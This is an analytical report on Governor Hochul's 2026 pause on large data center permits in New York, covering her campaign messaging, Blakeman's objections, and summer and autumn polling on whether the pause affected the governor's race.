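Stream's $707 million offer exceeds the state's new $500 million benchmark if all of it counts as community investment, but falls $214 million short if only the $285.8 million for the county, town and schools counts. Spread evenly over 30 years, $500 million would be about $16.7 million a year, more than twice the starting annual payment of $7 million that Stream has offered.

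Stream also promised to spend $268 million on electrical equipment at the park and not to apply for NYPA's cheap hydropower or for discounts from the utility, National Grid. Those promises do more for ratepayers than the rest of the package, since they keep some costs off other customers' bills. But if the data center drove up the price of power, a household in Syracuse or Buffalo would pay more without compensation, while the community payments went to Genesee County.

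## How Hochul campaigned on the pause

Hochul ordered one state agency to set aside certain permit applications and another to conduct a study. In public, she talked about what voters might fear from a large data center, such as higher electric bills, a strained water supply or constant noise. By the last week of October, her closing pitch centered on the pause and lowering costs, according to Campbell.

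### From official roundtables to a campaign ad

Hochul first promoted the pause at government events. On July 16, two days after signing the order, she met elected officials, nonprofit leaders and community members at the Capitol in Albany. She told them that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise, according to WSKG (2026). Trump had given Hochul an opponent better known than Blakeman by attacking the order in a social media post. He called it a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere, WXXI News reported on July 16.

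She then went to discuss data centers in places where developers wanted to build them. WAMC's *Gov. Kathy Hochul talks data centers, housing, bringing Olympics back* (2026) shows her at a roundtable on July 20 in Kenmore, a village in the Town of Tonawanda, where residents had been fighting a 300 MW project. On July 29 she was in Henrietta, outside Rochester. Sharp (2026) reported in *What happens when data centers become obsolete?* that Hochul was traveling the state to hear people's concerns and wanted a plan for data centers that are no longer useful.

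Hochul's first television ads were about subjects other than the pause. Her campaign released two on August 20, at the start of a multimillion-dollar effort that it said would run statewide through Election Day (*Hochul launches multimillion-dollar statewide ad campaign through Election Day*, 2026). In "Every Penny", Hochul recalled her first job, at a pizzeria in Buffalo, and took credit for free school meals and middle-class tax cuts. The second, "100%", tied Blakeman to Trump, who had called him "100% MAGA" (City & State, 2026).

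About a month later, Hochul's campaign released an ad devoted to the pause. On September 23, Krichevsky (2026), in *Hochul runs on halting data centers in new ad*, described the ad as a bet that the moratorium was good politics. The headline's "halting" overstates the order, which holds up only some state permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. Campbell linked to an ad about the pause in Google's public archive of political advertising, so at least one ran through Google. The August announcement covered broadcast, cable, streaming and digital advertising but gave only a rough total for the whole effort, so it does not show how much the campaign spent on the data center ad or where that ad ran most.

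### The East Fishkill proposal

On October 6 Hochul campaigned on the pause at Fishkill Farms, in the Hudson Valley town of East Fishkill in Dutchess County. A company called Treetop had asked NYISO to study whether the grid could supply a 1,000 MW AI data center on the edge of the town. That is 20 times the order's threshold. It is also more than ten times the size of the largest data center now in New York, according to WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026).

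Before a public hearing on June 25, organizers outside the town hall chanted "We can't drink data!" Dozens of people came to the hearing to support a local moratorium. The town board then voted unanimously not to permit or consider data centers over 20 MW until July 2029. Its resolution cited rising energy costs and groundwater already affected by three Superfund sites, which are on the federal list for hazardous waste cleanup.

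Vielkind (2026) wrote in *NY gov race pits old immigration playbook against new outrage* that East Fishkill had "successfully, if temporarily, nixed" the proposal. But Treetop had never submitted an application or site plan to the town, and local zoning already prohibited standalone data centers, according to News 12's *East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers* (2026). By the day after the vote, the project was no longer in NYISO's queue. Treetop did not answer WAMC's requests for comment, so it is unclear whether local opposition was the reason.

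East Fishkill was a good place to talk about local control because residents had organized against a huge project and their elected board had sided with them. The farm setting also made the worry about water easy to picture. The farm's owner, Josh Morgenthau, said that communities needed room to grow but should not sacrifice shared resources to do so, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers*.

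The town was a weaker example of what Hochul's order had achieved. The board acted 19 days before she signed the order, which had no evident part in stopping Treetop. The town's moratorium is also stricter than hers, with a lower threshold and an end date about two years after the state's target. But the town's supervisor, Nicholas D'Alessandro, did suggest that the crowd take their concerns to the governor, and said the local moratorium would give the town time to see what state lawmakers did.

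### A state event on the campaign trail

Hochul toured the farm and held a roundtable with two Democratic members of Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York City and Pat Ryan of the Hudson Valley. State Senators Kristen Gonzalez and Michelle Hinchey also attended. Gonzalez was still pressing Hochul to sign the Legislature's stricter bill, but the two appeared together at the farm in support of tough rules.

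The governor's office announced the visit, photographed it and published a transcript of what Hochul told reporters. But in *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan*, Guerra (2026) wrote that Hochul "hit the campaign trail" that day. In *Hochul gets a vitamin AOC shot*, Lisa (2026) also treated the visit as part of the race, noting that the two representatives had praised the governor's fight against data centers a month before Election Day. Hochul announced no new restriction. The event revisited the July order, according to *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable*.

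Ocasio-Cortez made the event's electoral purpose plain. She called Blakeman "a uniquely dangerous candidate" who wanted to "turn over the entire state to these tech oligarchs", and predicted that people would be eager to vote in November. She exaggerated his position. Blakeman opposed the pause, but he supported local control and said he would work with technology companies to limit their use of water and energy.

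### Hochul's promises and the order

Hochul campaigned on both the order and policies that did not yet exist. The table compares some of her main points with the situation in early October.

| What Hochul said | What was in place |
|---|---|
| Data centers "will only go in communities that want them" | Towns could already refuse them through zoning; the order gives towns no new veto |
| Data centers should not get a "single tax break" | The order repeals no tax breaks; repealing the state sales tax exemptions needs the Legislature |
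| They will bring their own power or pay a premium | The PSC was working on rules but had set no rates or dates |
| The pause protects water supplies | It delays projects while the state studies water use; it sets no new limit on withdrawals |
| Proposed data centers would need about a third of the state's generating capacity | About right for the whole interconnection queue, which includes factories and many projects that companies will never build |

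The claim about generating capacity sounds more alarming than the forecasts justify, because NYISO expects less than a quarter of the requested demand to be on the grid by 2040.

Hochul's promise about communities depends on who counts as the community, because a town board can welcome a data center that people just across the town line oppose. Neither the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, which objects to Stream's project at STAMP, nor neighboring Orleans County has a vote on it. The promise would protect them only if the state gave neighbors a formal say, which Hochul's order does not do.

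When Hochul warned about utility bills, she was also answering an attack. Early in the race, Blakeman ran a statewide television ad about his plan to cut electric bills in half, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *Blakeman Launches TV Ad Focused on Cutting Electricity Costs*. A super PAC supporting him, which may not coordinate with his campaign, also ran ads blaming Hochul for rising utility costs. The pause let her say she was protecting voters from higher bills, but it could not lower the bills they were already paying.

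### Whom the message was for

Most of the people who might live near a hyperscale data center are upstate. "They're not coming to Manhattan," Hochul said of the developers in a July television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Kathy Hochul*. She said small upstate communities lacked the power to negotiate with large companies. This was one of the better-founded parts of her message. In September, her administration published guidance to help towns negotiate.

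Many of these communities vote Republican. Gonzalez spent nine days touring the state in late summer, with stops in Buffalo and the Finger Lakes, and said she had sat in the living rooms of Trump voters who felt that technology companies were bullying their towns. She told Vielkind for an earlier column, *How attacking data centers became smart politics for the left and right* (2026), that their main worry was their electric bills. Her account fits the polls, in which even Republicans favored the pause more often than they opposed it. But Gonzalez was campaigning for her own bill and met people who were already fighting data centers, so her tour is weak evidence of what upstate voters in general think.

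New York City's progressives were unlikely to have a 300 MW complex built next door, but they too could face higher power prices, and many distrust large technology companies. Hochul is a moderate who needs high turnout in the city, and Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist, argued that issues like data centers would endear the governor to those voters. Ocasio-Cortez also had a policy reason to support Hochul, since her own House bill called for a national data center moratorium. News 12 linked to that bill in June when it reported that lawmakers from both major parties were backing moratoriums.

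The issue also let Hochul appeal to independents without asking them to take a side in an older partisan dispute. Michael Dawidziak, a political consultant on Long Island, told Vielkind that it was hard to say how opinion on data centers split by party. He expected candidates to talk about them a great deal because an issue that frightens voters is "a potent political issue to use."

That made it harder for Hochul to present the issue as a contest between the parties, though she could still draw a clear contrast with Blakeman on the pause. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican defending a Hudson Valley seat, ran an ad attacking his Democratic opponent, Cait Conley, for consulting for AI companies and for saying "we need data centers". Lawler and Blakeman held a joint event about 30 miles from Fishkill Farms the same week Hochul visited.

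Her contrast with Trump had a similar weakness. In mid-September she said the federal government had "turned their back" on its responsibility to protect Americans. She and Trump plainly disagreed on the moratorium, but he had supported the main idea in her January plan, that data centers should pay more for power or bring their own, as French reported at the time. Blakeman's campaign was an easier target because it used AI to make attack ads, which her campaign mocked.

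### "Pro-technology, pro-innovation"

Hochul wanted companies to know that New York was still open to them. "We want AI companies to invest here, grow their businesses, and do well," she said in a video on the day she signed the order, according to NOTUS. In the October debate she called her policy "pro-technology, pro-innovation".

Hochul reconciled the two positions by distinguishing data centers from other technology businesses. In the July interview she said she was saving the state's limited resources for "the real innovation economy", citing Micron, which is building a memory chip factory near Syracuse. A chip factory also uses a lot of power, but it employs far more people than a data center. On that view, a state that is short of electricity can refuse some data centers to leave power for businesses that employ more people. The argument is reasonable as long as the grid is short of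 power, but it is weaker against a data center that brings its own supply.

In August Hochul told Axios that Democrats should avoid demonizing business and concentrate on protecting their constituents. Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026) reported that she said she had not designed her data center platform with politics in mind, but that she wanted Democrats to win and that they should "embrace it" if her approach helped them. A month later her campaign was advertising the policy.

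Hochul used softer language than Ocasio-Cortez, who attacked "tech oligarchs". At Fishkill, Hochul said that "leadership doesn't mean saying yes to everything." Together they could reach voters who disliked technology companies without Hochul having to insult the companies herself.

The businesses she wanted to reassure had some reason to accept this. Tech:NYC preferred her order to the Legislature's bill, and some technology money supported her reelection. WAMC's *Cute kids for NY Gov. Hochul, paid for by Uber* (2026) reports that Uber funded a super PAC that ran ads for her, and that viewers could not tell without looking up state records. The law bars her campaign from coordinating with the group. Uber is not one of the developers the pause holds up, so its support is no evidence that she went easy on data centers, but it does fit poorly with a message about standing up to technology companies.

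### The pause among her other themes

Trump was the most constant theme of the campaign against Blakeman. One of Hochul's first two television ads was about him, and she still brought him up repeatedly in the October debate. FOX 5 NY's *NY Democratic Party launches ad campaign attacking Blakeman* reported that the state Democratic Party paid for a separate seven-figure ad campaign against Blakeman's "dangerous agenda". The other constant theme was the cost of living, and the argument about electric bills made the pause part of it.

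Blakeman talked about immigration more than Hochul did. At the event with Lawler, he denounced a new state law that limits cooperation between local police and federal immigration authorities, and he appeared with the parents of a student who prosecutors say was killed in Chicago by an undocumented immigrant. Hochul responded that Republicans were misrepresenting the law, which she said still let police contact those authorities. She also said the state should hand over people convicted of serious offenses. But she spent most of her time that day on data centers, Vielkind reported. Republicans had done better than expected in 2022 by campaigning on crime and immigration, so she had good reason to want voters to focus on other issues.

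Campbell's description of the pause as a "centerpiece" fits the last six weeks of the campaign better than the summer, when Hochul promoted it mainly in her role as governor and her television ads were about other subjects. By October it was her campaign's most prominent new policy. But her attacks on Trump also gave voters a reason to reject Blakeman that had nothing to do with data centers.

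## Blakeman's case against the pause and the replies to it

Blakeman opposed the pause from the day Hochul ordered it. In a statement that AP reported on July 14, he said she "doesn't work with local governments and business leaders". He wanted local governments to be free to make deals with technology companies when a project promised enough economic benefit. By October he was also arguing that Hochul had acted too late, that she was driving business away and that New Yorkers could end up paying for it.

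### The exchange on October 13

The candidates debated once, for an hour, three weeks before the election. Campbell reported that Hochul boasted of the pause and of the rebate checks of up to $200 that the state was sending to offset utility costs. Roy (2026), in *Hochul-Blakeman debate*, counted data centers among the candidates' sharp differences.

Hochul said the state needed the year to study data centers' effects on water and energy and to work out what host communities should get. She said towns and counties could not handle some of the infrastructure questions or negotiate with very large corporations. Blakeman answered that communities should decide for themselves.

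Blakeman also attacked Hochul's timing. She had said she needed time to figure out a policy, and he asked, "What have you been doing for the last four years?" Campbell quoted him asking why she had not put "all the stakeholders in the same room" instead of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world". Hochul said she was "trying to have a smart policy".

They also argued about upstate land. Hochul said Blakeman wanted data centers on farmland, then told him, "You want oil and gas rigs all over upstate New York." Blakeman readily agreed that he would lift the state's ban on large-scale fracking, which extracts gas by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. He said Pennsylvania had done well from drilling in the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation that extends into New York, and accused Hochul of crowding out dairy farms with solar panels.

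Hochul described Blakeman's position on drilling colorfully but correctly. Her line about farmland was less fair, because Blakeman wanted to let each community decide whether to allow a data center on its farmland.

### Whether Hochul acted too late

There was much less to prepare for in 2022, when the interconnection queue held six large projects. According to Linklaters (2026), about two-thirds of the power requested by May 2026 had entered the queue in 2025.

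Blakeman's charge is stronger for 2025 than for earlier years. If few projects had dropped out, projects in the queue already totaled roughly 4,000 MW at the start of 2025, about an eighth of the state's summer peak. Hochul did not present her plan until January 2026, and the PSC opened its proceeding in February.

Hochul had also faced a smaller version of the problem in 2022, when she approved a moratorium on some cryptocurrency mining on similar grounds, according to a New York Post story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The PSC had let some municipal utilities charge cryptocurrency miners special rates since 2018. The state therefore had some experience with computing companies that use a lot of power and could have started on general rules before the AI projects arrived.

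For other critics, the failure to prepare was a failure to add power supply. Ken Girardin, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, blamed high electric rates on the state's own policies, especially its 2019 climate law. He told the Washington Free Beacon that the law had kept new power plants from coming online (*Hochul’s Halt of Data Center Construction in New York*, 2026). On this view, data centers are a distraction from Hochul's failure to add supply. But much of that history predates her time as governor. Andrew Cuomo signed the climate law, and the Indian Point nuclear plant north of New York City closed in 2021 while he was governor.

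Blakeman's complaint that Hochul was late is separate from his opposition to any pause, but the two are consistent. If the state had written its rules in 2024, developers would have known what to expect and Hochul would have had no reason to stop their permits.

That does not settle what a governor should do in July 2026, when the applications are in but the rules are unfinished. The less prepared the state was, the stronger the case for holding the permits until it was ready. Blakeman could have proposed temporary rules, such as minimum payments for any data center that connected before the PSC finished its work. A meeting of stakeholders might have produced such rules, but it would not have stopped DEC from approving projects in the meantime.

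He also called Hochul's policy too little, too late, according to Campbell. The "too little" part is harder to reconcile with his opposition to the pause, unless he meant that she should have done more about power supply.

### Whether business is leaving

Blakeman accused Hochul of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses", and several trade groups had made similar criticisms in July. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said investment and jobs would "flow elsewhere rather than to New York", Newsday reported. Justin Wilcox of Upstate United, a business group, said the order sent "mixed signals" and would prolong uncertainty for companies considering the state.

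Construction groups worried that their members would lose work they expected to do soon. Marc Herbst of the Long Island Contractors' Association told WSHU that "real work disappears" for the crews who build roads and power lines for data centers. He hoped the pause would be short. Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs" and accused Hochul of "taking her ball and going home".

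At a roundtable in Henrietta on July 29, Hochul said data centers brought few lasting jobs for their size and their demands on utilities, according to Finger Lakes Public Radio (2026). That is a reasonable answer to a county hoping for permanent jobs, but it doesn't help a contractor whose work ends when the building opens. She answered the unions by pointing to wage standards and local hiring on future projects, which could improve later jobs but would not replace any that the pause delays.

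Her other answer was that clear rules would attract companies. Once they knew what New York expected, she said, "they'll come back to New York on our terms." This is plausible for a developer who wants certainty and can wait, but it depends on the state finishing on time, and the order itself sets no one-year limit, as Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out.

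The predictions that investment would leave are hard to check because the groups made them within days of the order, before companies had much time to react. Stream, the developer with the most at stake, kept its deal to buy land in Genesee County. AP noted that New York had not been a destination for the largest data centers, and Wilcox acknowledged that developers were "far more likely" to approach Virginia or Texas.

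Two other pieces of evidence about the business climate predate the pause, so neither shows its effect. Hochul said in the debate that New York had the fastest-growing economy of any state, which Roy noted was true at least for the second quarter of 2026. That quarter ended two weeks before she signed the order. The Washington Free Beacon discussed the pause alongside a threat by the investment firm Citadel to cancel a $6 billion project in New York City, but Citadel made that threat in May, in a dispute with the city's mayor over a tax on second homes.

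The effect of a year's delay depends on how far along a project is. In a letter asking Hochul to veto the Legislature's bill, Scott Gray, the senior Republican on the Assembly's energy committee, wrote that grid studies, engineering and construction would keep any large data center in New York from drawing power for at least three years. The New York State Assembly's *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560* describes the letter. A project still in its grid studies could finish them during the pause and lose little time, but one that needed only a DEC permit to start building could lose the whole year.

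Business groups were also divided over Hochul's pause. Some embraced the order, according to the New York Building Congress's *NY Building Congress, Contractors Decry Data Center Moratorium* (2026), while construction groups attacked it. Tech:NYC, which had called twelve months "far too long", said by October it preferred her approach to the Legislature's.

Opinion was also divided on Long Island, where Blakeman is a county executive. In June, Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association, a business group, objected that the Legislature's bill for a blanket moratorium would block even a project that helped the economy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Pass Roadblock For New Data Centers*. She wanted the state to judge projects case by case. After Hochul's order, Kevin McDonald of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental group, said the state should understand the full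 effect on its natural resources, particularly on Long Island. He did not want to keep data centers out, and called them "an inevitability" in WSKG's *Long Island leaders praise 1-year moratorium on large data centers* (2026).

### Whether towns should decide

Blakeman's position on local control was close to Hochul's in late May, when French reported that Hochul considered siting a local matter. In July, Hochul still said that hosting a data center was "a community's choice".

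The order does not affect town approvals, so a town that does not want a data center loses nothing. In Lysander, where Central Current reported that the pause was blocking a potential project for the time being, the town board had already voted for its own moratorium. Blakeman's objection applies to towns that want a data center, because the developer may have to wait for a DEC permit even after the town approves the project. Wilcox had a point about those towns when he said a statewide moratorium "strips away local control" over projects that could be pivotal to a community's growth.

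Hochul replied that a town with the right to decide may still get a bad deal. In the interview excerpted in Grabien's *Gov. Hochul on One-Year Ban on Large-Scale Data Centers*, she said that talking to local officials had changed her mind. She said they lacked the leverage to demand larger benefits, or to make companies bring their own power or pay more for the grid.

Solving part of this problem did not require a pause. The state's guidance for host towns, published in September, would be just as useful to planning boards if DEC were still issuing permits, so Blakeman could have kept the guidance and dropped the moratorium.

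Blakeman had no such easy answer on electricity. A town board cannot set electric rates, and a 500 MW data center affects power prices outside the town. Even if each town made the best deal it could for itself, people in the next county could still pay more for power. A state that left siting to the towns would need its own rules on power costs. Blakeman could have accepted the need for those rules and still opposed the pause.

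Blakeman had a model in Texas, where Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, told regulators to charge data centers for all the electrical infrastructure built to serve them. Abbott said the companies had "dug their own grave" by failing to win community support, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026).

### Trump's "liquid gold"

Blakeman also said the pause could cost New Yorkers money, an argument Trump made most fully. On July 15, the day after Hochul signed the order, Trump wrote on his social media site that taxes and jobs from data centers "amount to LIQUID GOLD." He said other states would now get them and that New York "should change its Policy, IMMEDIATELY."

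Trump also wrote that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in the state (Reisman, 2026, *Trump knocks Hochul’s data center moratorium*). That was false, because the order suspends only DEC's review of incomplete applications for the largest sites, as Beveridge & Diamond noted.

Hochul answered on social media within hours that New Yorkers deserved "more than scraps", according to *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (Stan, 2026). The next day, at the Capitol, she said she did not consider handing over "taxpayer dollars without conditions" to be liquid gold. Trump had set one condition, on which he and Hochul agreed. In the fuller text in Newsquawk's *US President Trump says New York should change data center policy immediately*, he says of the companies, "They must pay for their own Water and Power".

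Blakeman named Alabama, Florida, Texas and Arizona as states seeking the companies New York was turning away. But Texas and Arizona were making their terms less generous. Texas wanted data centers to pay for their infrastructure, and Arizona had suspended new sales tax breaks for them in June.

The money at stake in a one-year delay is smaller than "liquid gold" suggests. Stream offered to pay the county, town and school district in Genesee County about $7 million in its first year, and it expected its builders to earn about $100 million a year. If Stream still built the project after the pause, those sums would arrive a year late. If Stream gave up, the area would lose them, but the state and local governments would keep whatever part of the $1.46 billion in proposed tax breaks they would have collected from another use of the site.

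Blakeman's warning is weaker if he meant electric bills. A new data center can lower average bills where the grid has power to spare, but New York expected to have very little to spare in the summer of 2026. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said other states had protected customers without halting investment. She cited a pledge Trump had obtained from leading technology companies to cover the energy costs of their data centers. The pledge protects customers only as long as the companies keep it. A utility could enforce a rate set by the PSC, but New York did not yet have such a rate.

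Blakeman was asking voters to trust towns to decide whether to accept data centers, but Trump, who had endorsed him, became less helpful as the summer went on. In an interview released in August, Trump said that communities refusing data centers were "making a mistake". On August 31 he wrote that the only reason to refuse one was to end up "backwards and poor", and he told Americans to "let Data Reign". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reported that the post frustrated and confused some of Trump's supporters.

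### What Blakeman offered instead

Instead of a pause, Blakeman proposed bringing the parties together and letting local governments decide on data centers. He acknowledged that water and energy supply were problems the state had to address.

Gray offered a more detailed Republican alternative. His bill would make large electricity users pay the costs of serving them and require closed-loop cooling to save water. Towns would keep control of siting, with minimum distances from homes, and companies could generate their own power. Gray's case against a moratorium is easier to defend than Blakeman's because he says what rules would replace it. But without a moratorium, a developer could get permits while the Legislature was still debating the bill.

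Blakeman promised to cut electric bills in half. A campaign release from June 29, published in WLEA's *New York State Residents Pay 70 Percent More* (2026), lists three sets of measures for doing so.

| Blakeman's measure | What it could do to bills |
|---|---|
| Return $2.4 billion in unspent money held by the state's energy research authority | A one-time credit, worth about 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour if spread over a year of the state's electricity use |
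| End a monthly charge for clean energy programs and the state's plan to put a price on carbon emissions | Removes some of the climate policy costs, which DPS put at about 10 percent of electric bills in total |
| Produce more natural gas and nuclear power in New York | Lowers the cost of the electricity itself, which Blakeman put at 30 percent of a bill |

Together, the measures would not cut bills in half. The release gives the average New York price as 29.99 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the credit would cut bills by about 5 percent for one year. It could cut household bills by more if businesses got none of it. Even if gas and nuclear plants made electricity free, bills would fall by 30 percent, based on Blakeman's figure. Removing every climate policy cost would bring the reduction to 40 percent at most.

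The part of an electricity bill that does not pay for power goes largely to wires, substations and property taxes. The June release puts that share at 70 percent and attributes it to "hidden taxes and green mandates." A February release, *Even a Democrat Admits Hochul’s Policies Are Driving Up Your Electricity Bill*, more accurately includes delivery charges in the share. The February release also promises to approve infrastructure projects and hold hearings on energy costs imposed by the state. Neither step would obviously reduce the cost of the existing wires.

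In August, Newsday asked experts about the candidates' energy plans. Girardin said fracking would help lower gas prices, and therefore heating and electricity costs, but that many other factors kept New York's energy expensive. Bob Howarth, a Cornell University ecologist who sits on the state's Climate Action Council, noted that Pennsylvania allows fracking and still has high bills. In May, Pennsylvania had the 15th-highest electric rates in the country and New York had the third-highest. Drilling might therefore narrow the gap with other states, though the comparison cannot show how much of Pennsylvania's advantage comes from gas.

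Gas from new wells would also take time to reach customers, because New York would first need pipelines and other equipment. In the debate, Blakeman also said that Indian Point should reopen, according to News 12's *New York gubernatorial candidates Hochul, Blakeman meet for first and only debate* (2026). Hochul did not commit to that but promoted her own plans for nuclear power, which experts told Newsday would take decades. South Shore Press' *Blakeman Vows To Scrap CLCPA, Slash Utility Bills* reports that Blakeman promised to "put an end to" the climate law on his first day, but a governor cannot repeal a statute alone, and Democrats controlled the Legislature.

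Hochul promised less than Blakeman. The state budget she approved in May included $1 billion for utility rebates, also a one-time payment, and changed how the state sets utility rates. It also delayed parts of the climate law, a step she defended by citing the cost to consumers. Her position on the law was therefore somewhat closer to Blakeman's than either campaign suggested.

Welcoming data centers could have made Blakeman's promise on bills harder to keep. If they opened before the new gas and nuclear power arrived, they would compete with households for the existing supply. He could have protected customers by making data centers bring their own power or pay a premium, as Hochul proposed, but none of the three measures in his June release mentions data centers.

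## What voters thought of the pause and whether it affected the result

In two statewide polls over the summer, supporters of a one-year moratorium on data center permits outnumbered opponents among both Democrats and Republicans. Blakeman therefore took the less popular position among Republicans when he opposed the pause. But very few voters named data centers as their most important issue, and Hochul's lead did not clearly grow after she ordered the pause.

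### Opinion of the pause

The first of the two polls was conducted from June 17 to 23, when the moratorium was still only a bill. The Siena Research Institute (2026) asked 1,120 registered voters whether measures the Legislature had just passed would be good or bad for New York. Forty-six percent said "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York" would be good, 21 percent said it would be bad, and the other third were in the middle or had no answer. The poll's margin of error was 3.6 percentage points.

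WSHU (2026) called that result a majority, but 46 percent is less than half. In the breakdown by party, only Democrats had a majority who called the moratorium good. The station also quoted the institute's pollster, Steven Greenberg, who said, "We don't see the typical partisan divide on this issue."

The Siena Research Institute (2026) asked about the pause again from August 3 to 6, three weeks after Hochul signed her order. This time it asked 691 likely voters whether the moratorium was "the right decision or the wrong decision for the state". Fifty-two percent said it was right and 25 percent said it was wrong, with a margin of error of 4.6 points.

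| Group | June: good / bad for New York (%) | August: right / wrong decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 / 21 | 52 / 25 |
| Democrats | 53 / 16 | 61 / 23 |
| Republicans | 40 / 27 | 40 / 27 |
| Independents and others | 40 / 24 | 51 / 24 |
| New York City | 46 / 19 | 51 / 28 |
| Downstate suburbs | 47 / 20 | 51 / 29 |
| Upstate | 45 / 24 | 54 / 20 |
| Union households | 58 / 20 | 54 / 23 |

The rise from 46 to 52 percent is weak evidence that the pause became more popular, because the two polls used different questions and surveyed different groups, since many registered voters do not vote. The Republican figures did not change, even though a Democratic governor had adopted the policy and Trump had attacked it. The August poll included only about 200 Republicans, so each of its Republican figures could be off by about eight points, but there is no sign that Trump turned his party against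 the pause.

Union households supported the moratorium in both polls, although leaders of the construction unions opposed it. These households include teachers, nurses and many others who would never work on a data center, so the figures are weak evidence of what construction union members thought. On Long Island, Blakeman's home region, Newsday reported in June that 47 percent backed the Legislature's one-year moratorium and 19 percent thought it was bad for the state.

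Support was lower for a policy that sounded more drastic. The Empire Center, a think tank critical of the moratorium, surveyed 600 likely voters from July 6 to 8 and reported that only one-third supported "a blanket ban". Most said data centers should build new power sources or make investments that would keep costs down for everyone else. The center argued from this that the state should let companies supply their own power instead of stopping them. But a voter could want the state to require such investments and also want it to hold permits until it had written the rules, which was roughly Hochul's position.

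In the institute's poll of September 11 to 17, likely voters opposed, by 63 to 25 percent, a new large data center in their own area after the moratorium expires, according to *Data center backlash becomes part of New York’s post-election debate* (2026). The poll reached 1,144 likely voters, with a margin of error of 3.9 points for the full sample. Not all of the 63 percent supported the pause. Blakeman wanted local governments to decide, and a voter who trusted the town board to refuse could agree with him.

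A national poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, had a similar result. Some of the hostility may be toward AI itself. In August, 52 percent of New York's likely voters viewed AI unfavorably and 29 percent favorably, according to Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll of Likely New York State Voters* (2026). Republicans also viewed it unfavorably, by 45 to 34 percent.

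### Support and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate. A policy with wide support can still change almost no votes if its supporters are voting on other issues.

In the August poll, many voters agreed with Hochul about data centers but did not support her, or even trust her more than Blakeman on energy. Forty percent of Republicans thought the pause was the right decision, but only 9 percent planned to vote for Hochul. Independents backed the pause by two to one but preferred Blakeman, 45 to 40 percent. Upstate voters approved of the pause by 54 to 20 percent, but they chose Blakeman by 47 to 43 percent when asked who would do a better job "developing New York's energy future".

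In June, 53 percent of voters named the cost of living as the most important issue facing New Yorkers, and 77 percent put it in their top two, according to Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026). Affordable housing came second, with 13 percent, and crime third, with 11 percent. Data centers were not among the six issues listed. Voters could name something else, but only 1 percent did. This result is a poor measure of concern about data centers, since people tend to choose from the list they hear, and neither candidate was campaigning on the subject in June.

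Hochul led Blakeman by 55 to 41 percent in Quinnipiac University's *NY Governor's Race* (2026), released on October 21. After her campaign had advertised the pause for about a month, 2 percent of voters in the poll named AI data centers as their most important issue, compared with 22 percent who named the economy and 19 percent who named the cost of living.

### What 2 percent of voters can do

In a group of 100 voters who split 55 to 41, as in that poll, two care most about data centers. If the pause won both over from Blakeman, the split without it would have been 53 to 43, and Hochul's lead would have been 10 points instead of 14. Each voter who switches changes the lead by two points in this example, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

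| Hochul's lead | Share of voters the pause must have switched to account for all of it | Her lead without the pause if it switched the whole 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 4.5 percent | 5 points |
| 14 points | 7 percent | 10 points |
| 19 points | 9.5 percent | 15 points |

Hochul could have gained at most four points from voters in this group changing sides. The real figure was surely lower, since some of them would have chosen her anyway and others may have wanted more data centers. If the group would have split evenly without the pause but backed her 80 to 20 because of it, she gained 1.2 points.

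The calculation may still understate the effect, because it counts only people who put data centers first. Hochul presented the pause as protection against higher electric bills, and a voter persuaded by that would probably have told a pollster that the main issue was the cost of living. In total, 41 percent of voters named either the economy or the cost of living as their main issue. If the pause won over one in twenty of them, that would be another 2 percent of the electorate and would add four points to the lead. At these generous rates, the two groups together would add about eight points, just short of the smallest lead in the autumn polls.

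One in twenty is a lot to expect from a policy that had not lowered anyone's bill. The state's utility rebate checks, Hochul's other policy on bills, were more popular than the pause. In the June poll, 67 percent said the checks would be good for New York, and 16 percent said they would be bad. If she gained among voters worried about costs, the checks may explain more of that gain than the pause does.

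Data centers could also affect the result through turnout. If one extra Hochul supporter voted because of the issue for every 100 people who would have voted anyway, her lead would grow by a little under a percentage point. Representative Ocasio-Cortez hoped for something like this among New York City's progressives. A poll of likely voters can't measure this effect precisely, because the pollster has to estimate who will vote.

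The pause could also have lost Hochul votes. A quarter of likely voters thought it was the wrong decision, and a contractor who expected to lose a year's work had a stronger reason to vote on the issue than most people who mildly approved of the pause. The 2 percent figure does not separate supporters of the pause from opponents.

### Hochul's lead before and after the order

Hochul's lead did not clearly rise after July 14 or after her campaign began advertising the policy on September 23, though a rise might be expected if the pause had a large effect.

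| Poll | Dates | Hochul's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Siena Research Institute, registered voters | June 17–23 | 20 points (52–32) |
| Siena Research Institute, likely voters | August 3–6 | 10 points (49–39) |
| Siena Research Institute (2026), likely voters | September 11–17 | 9 points (50–41) |
| Quinnipiac University, likely voters | Released September 23 | 19 points (58–39) |
| Quinnipiac University | Released October 21 | 14 points (55–41) |
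| Siena Research Institute | Released October 28 | 14 points |

The September Quinnipiac figures come from *Quinnipiac Poll has Hochul leading Blakeman by 19 points* (Katz, 2026), and the last row comes from *New Siena poll has Hochul up 14 points over Blakeman* (Lewis, 2026).

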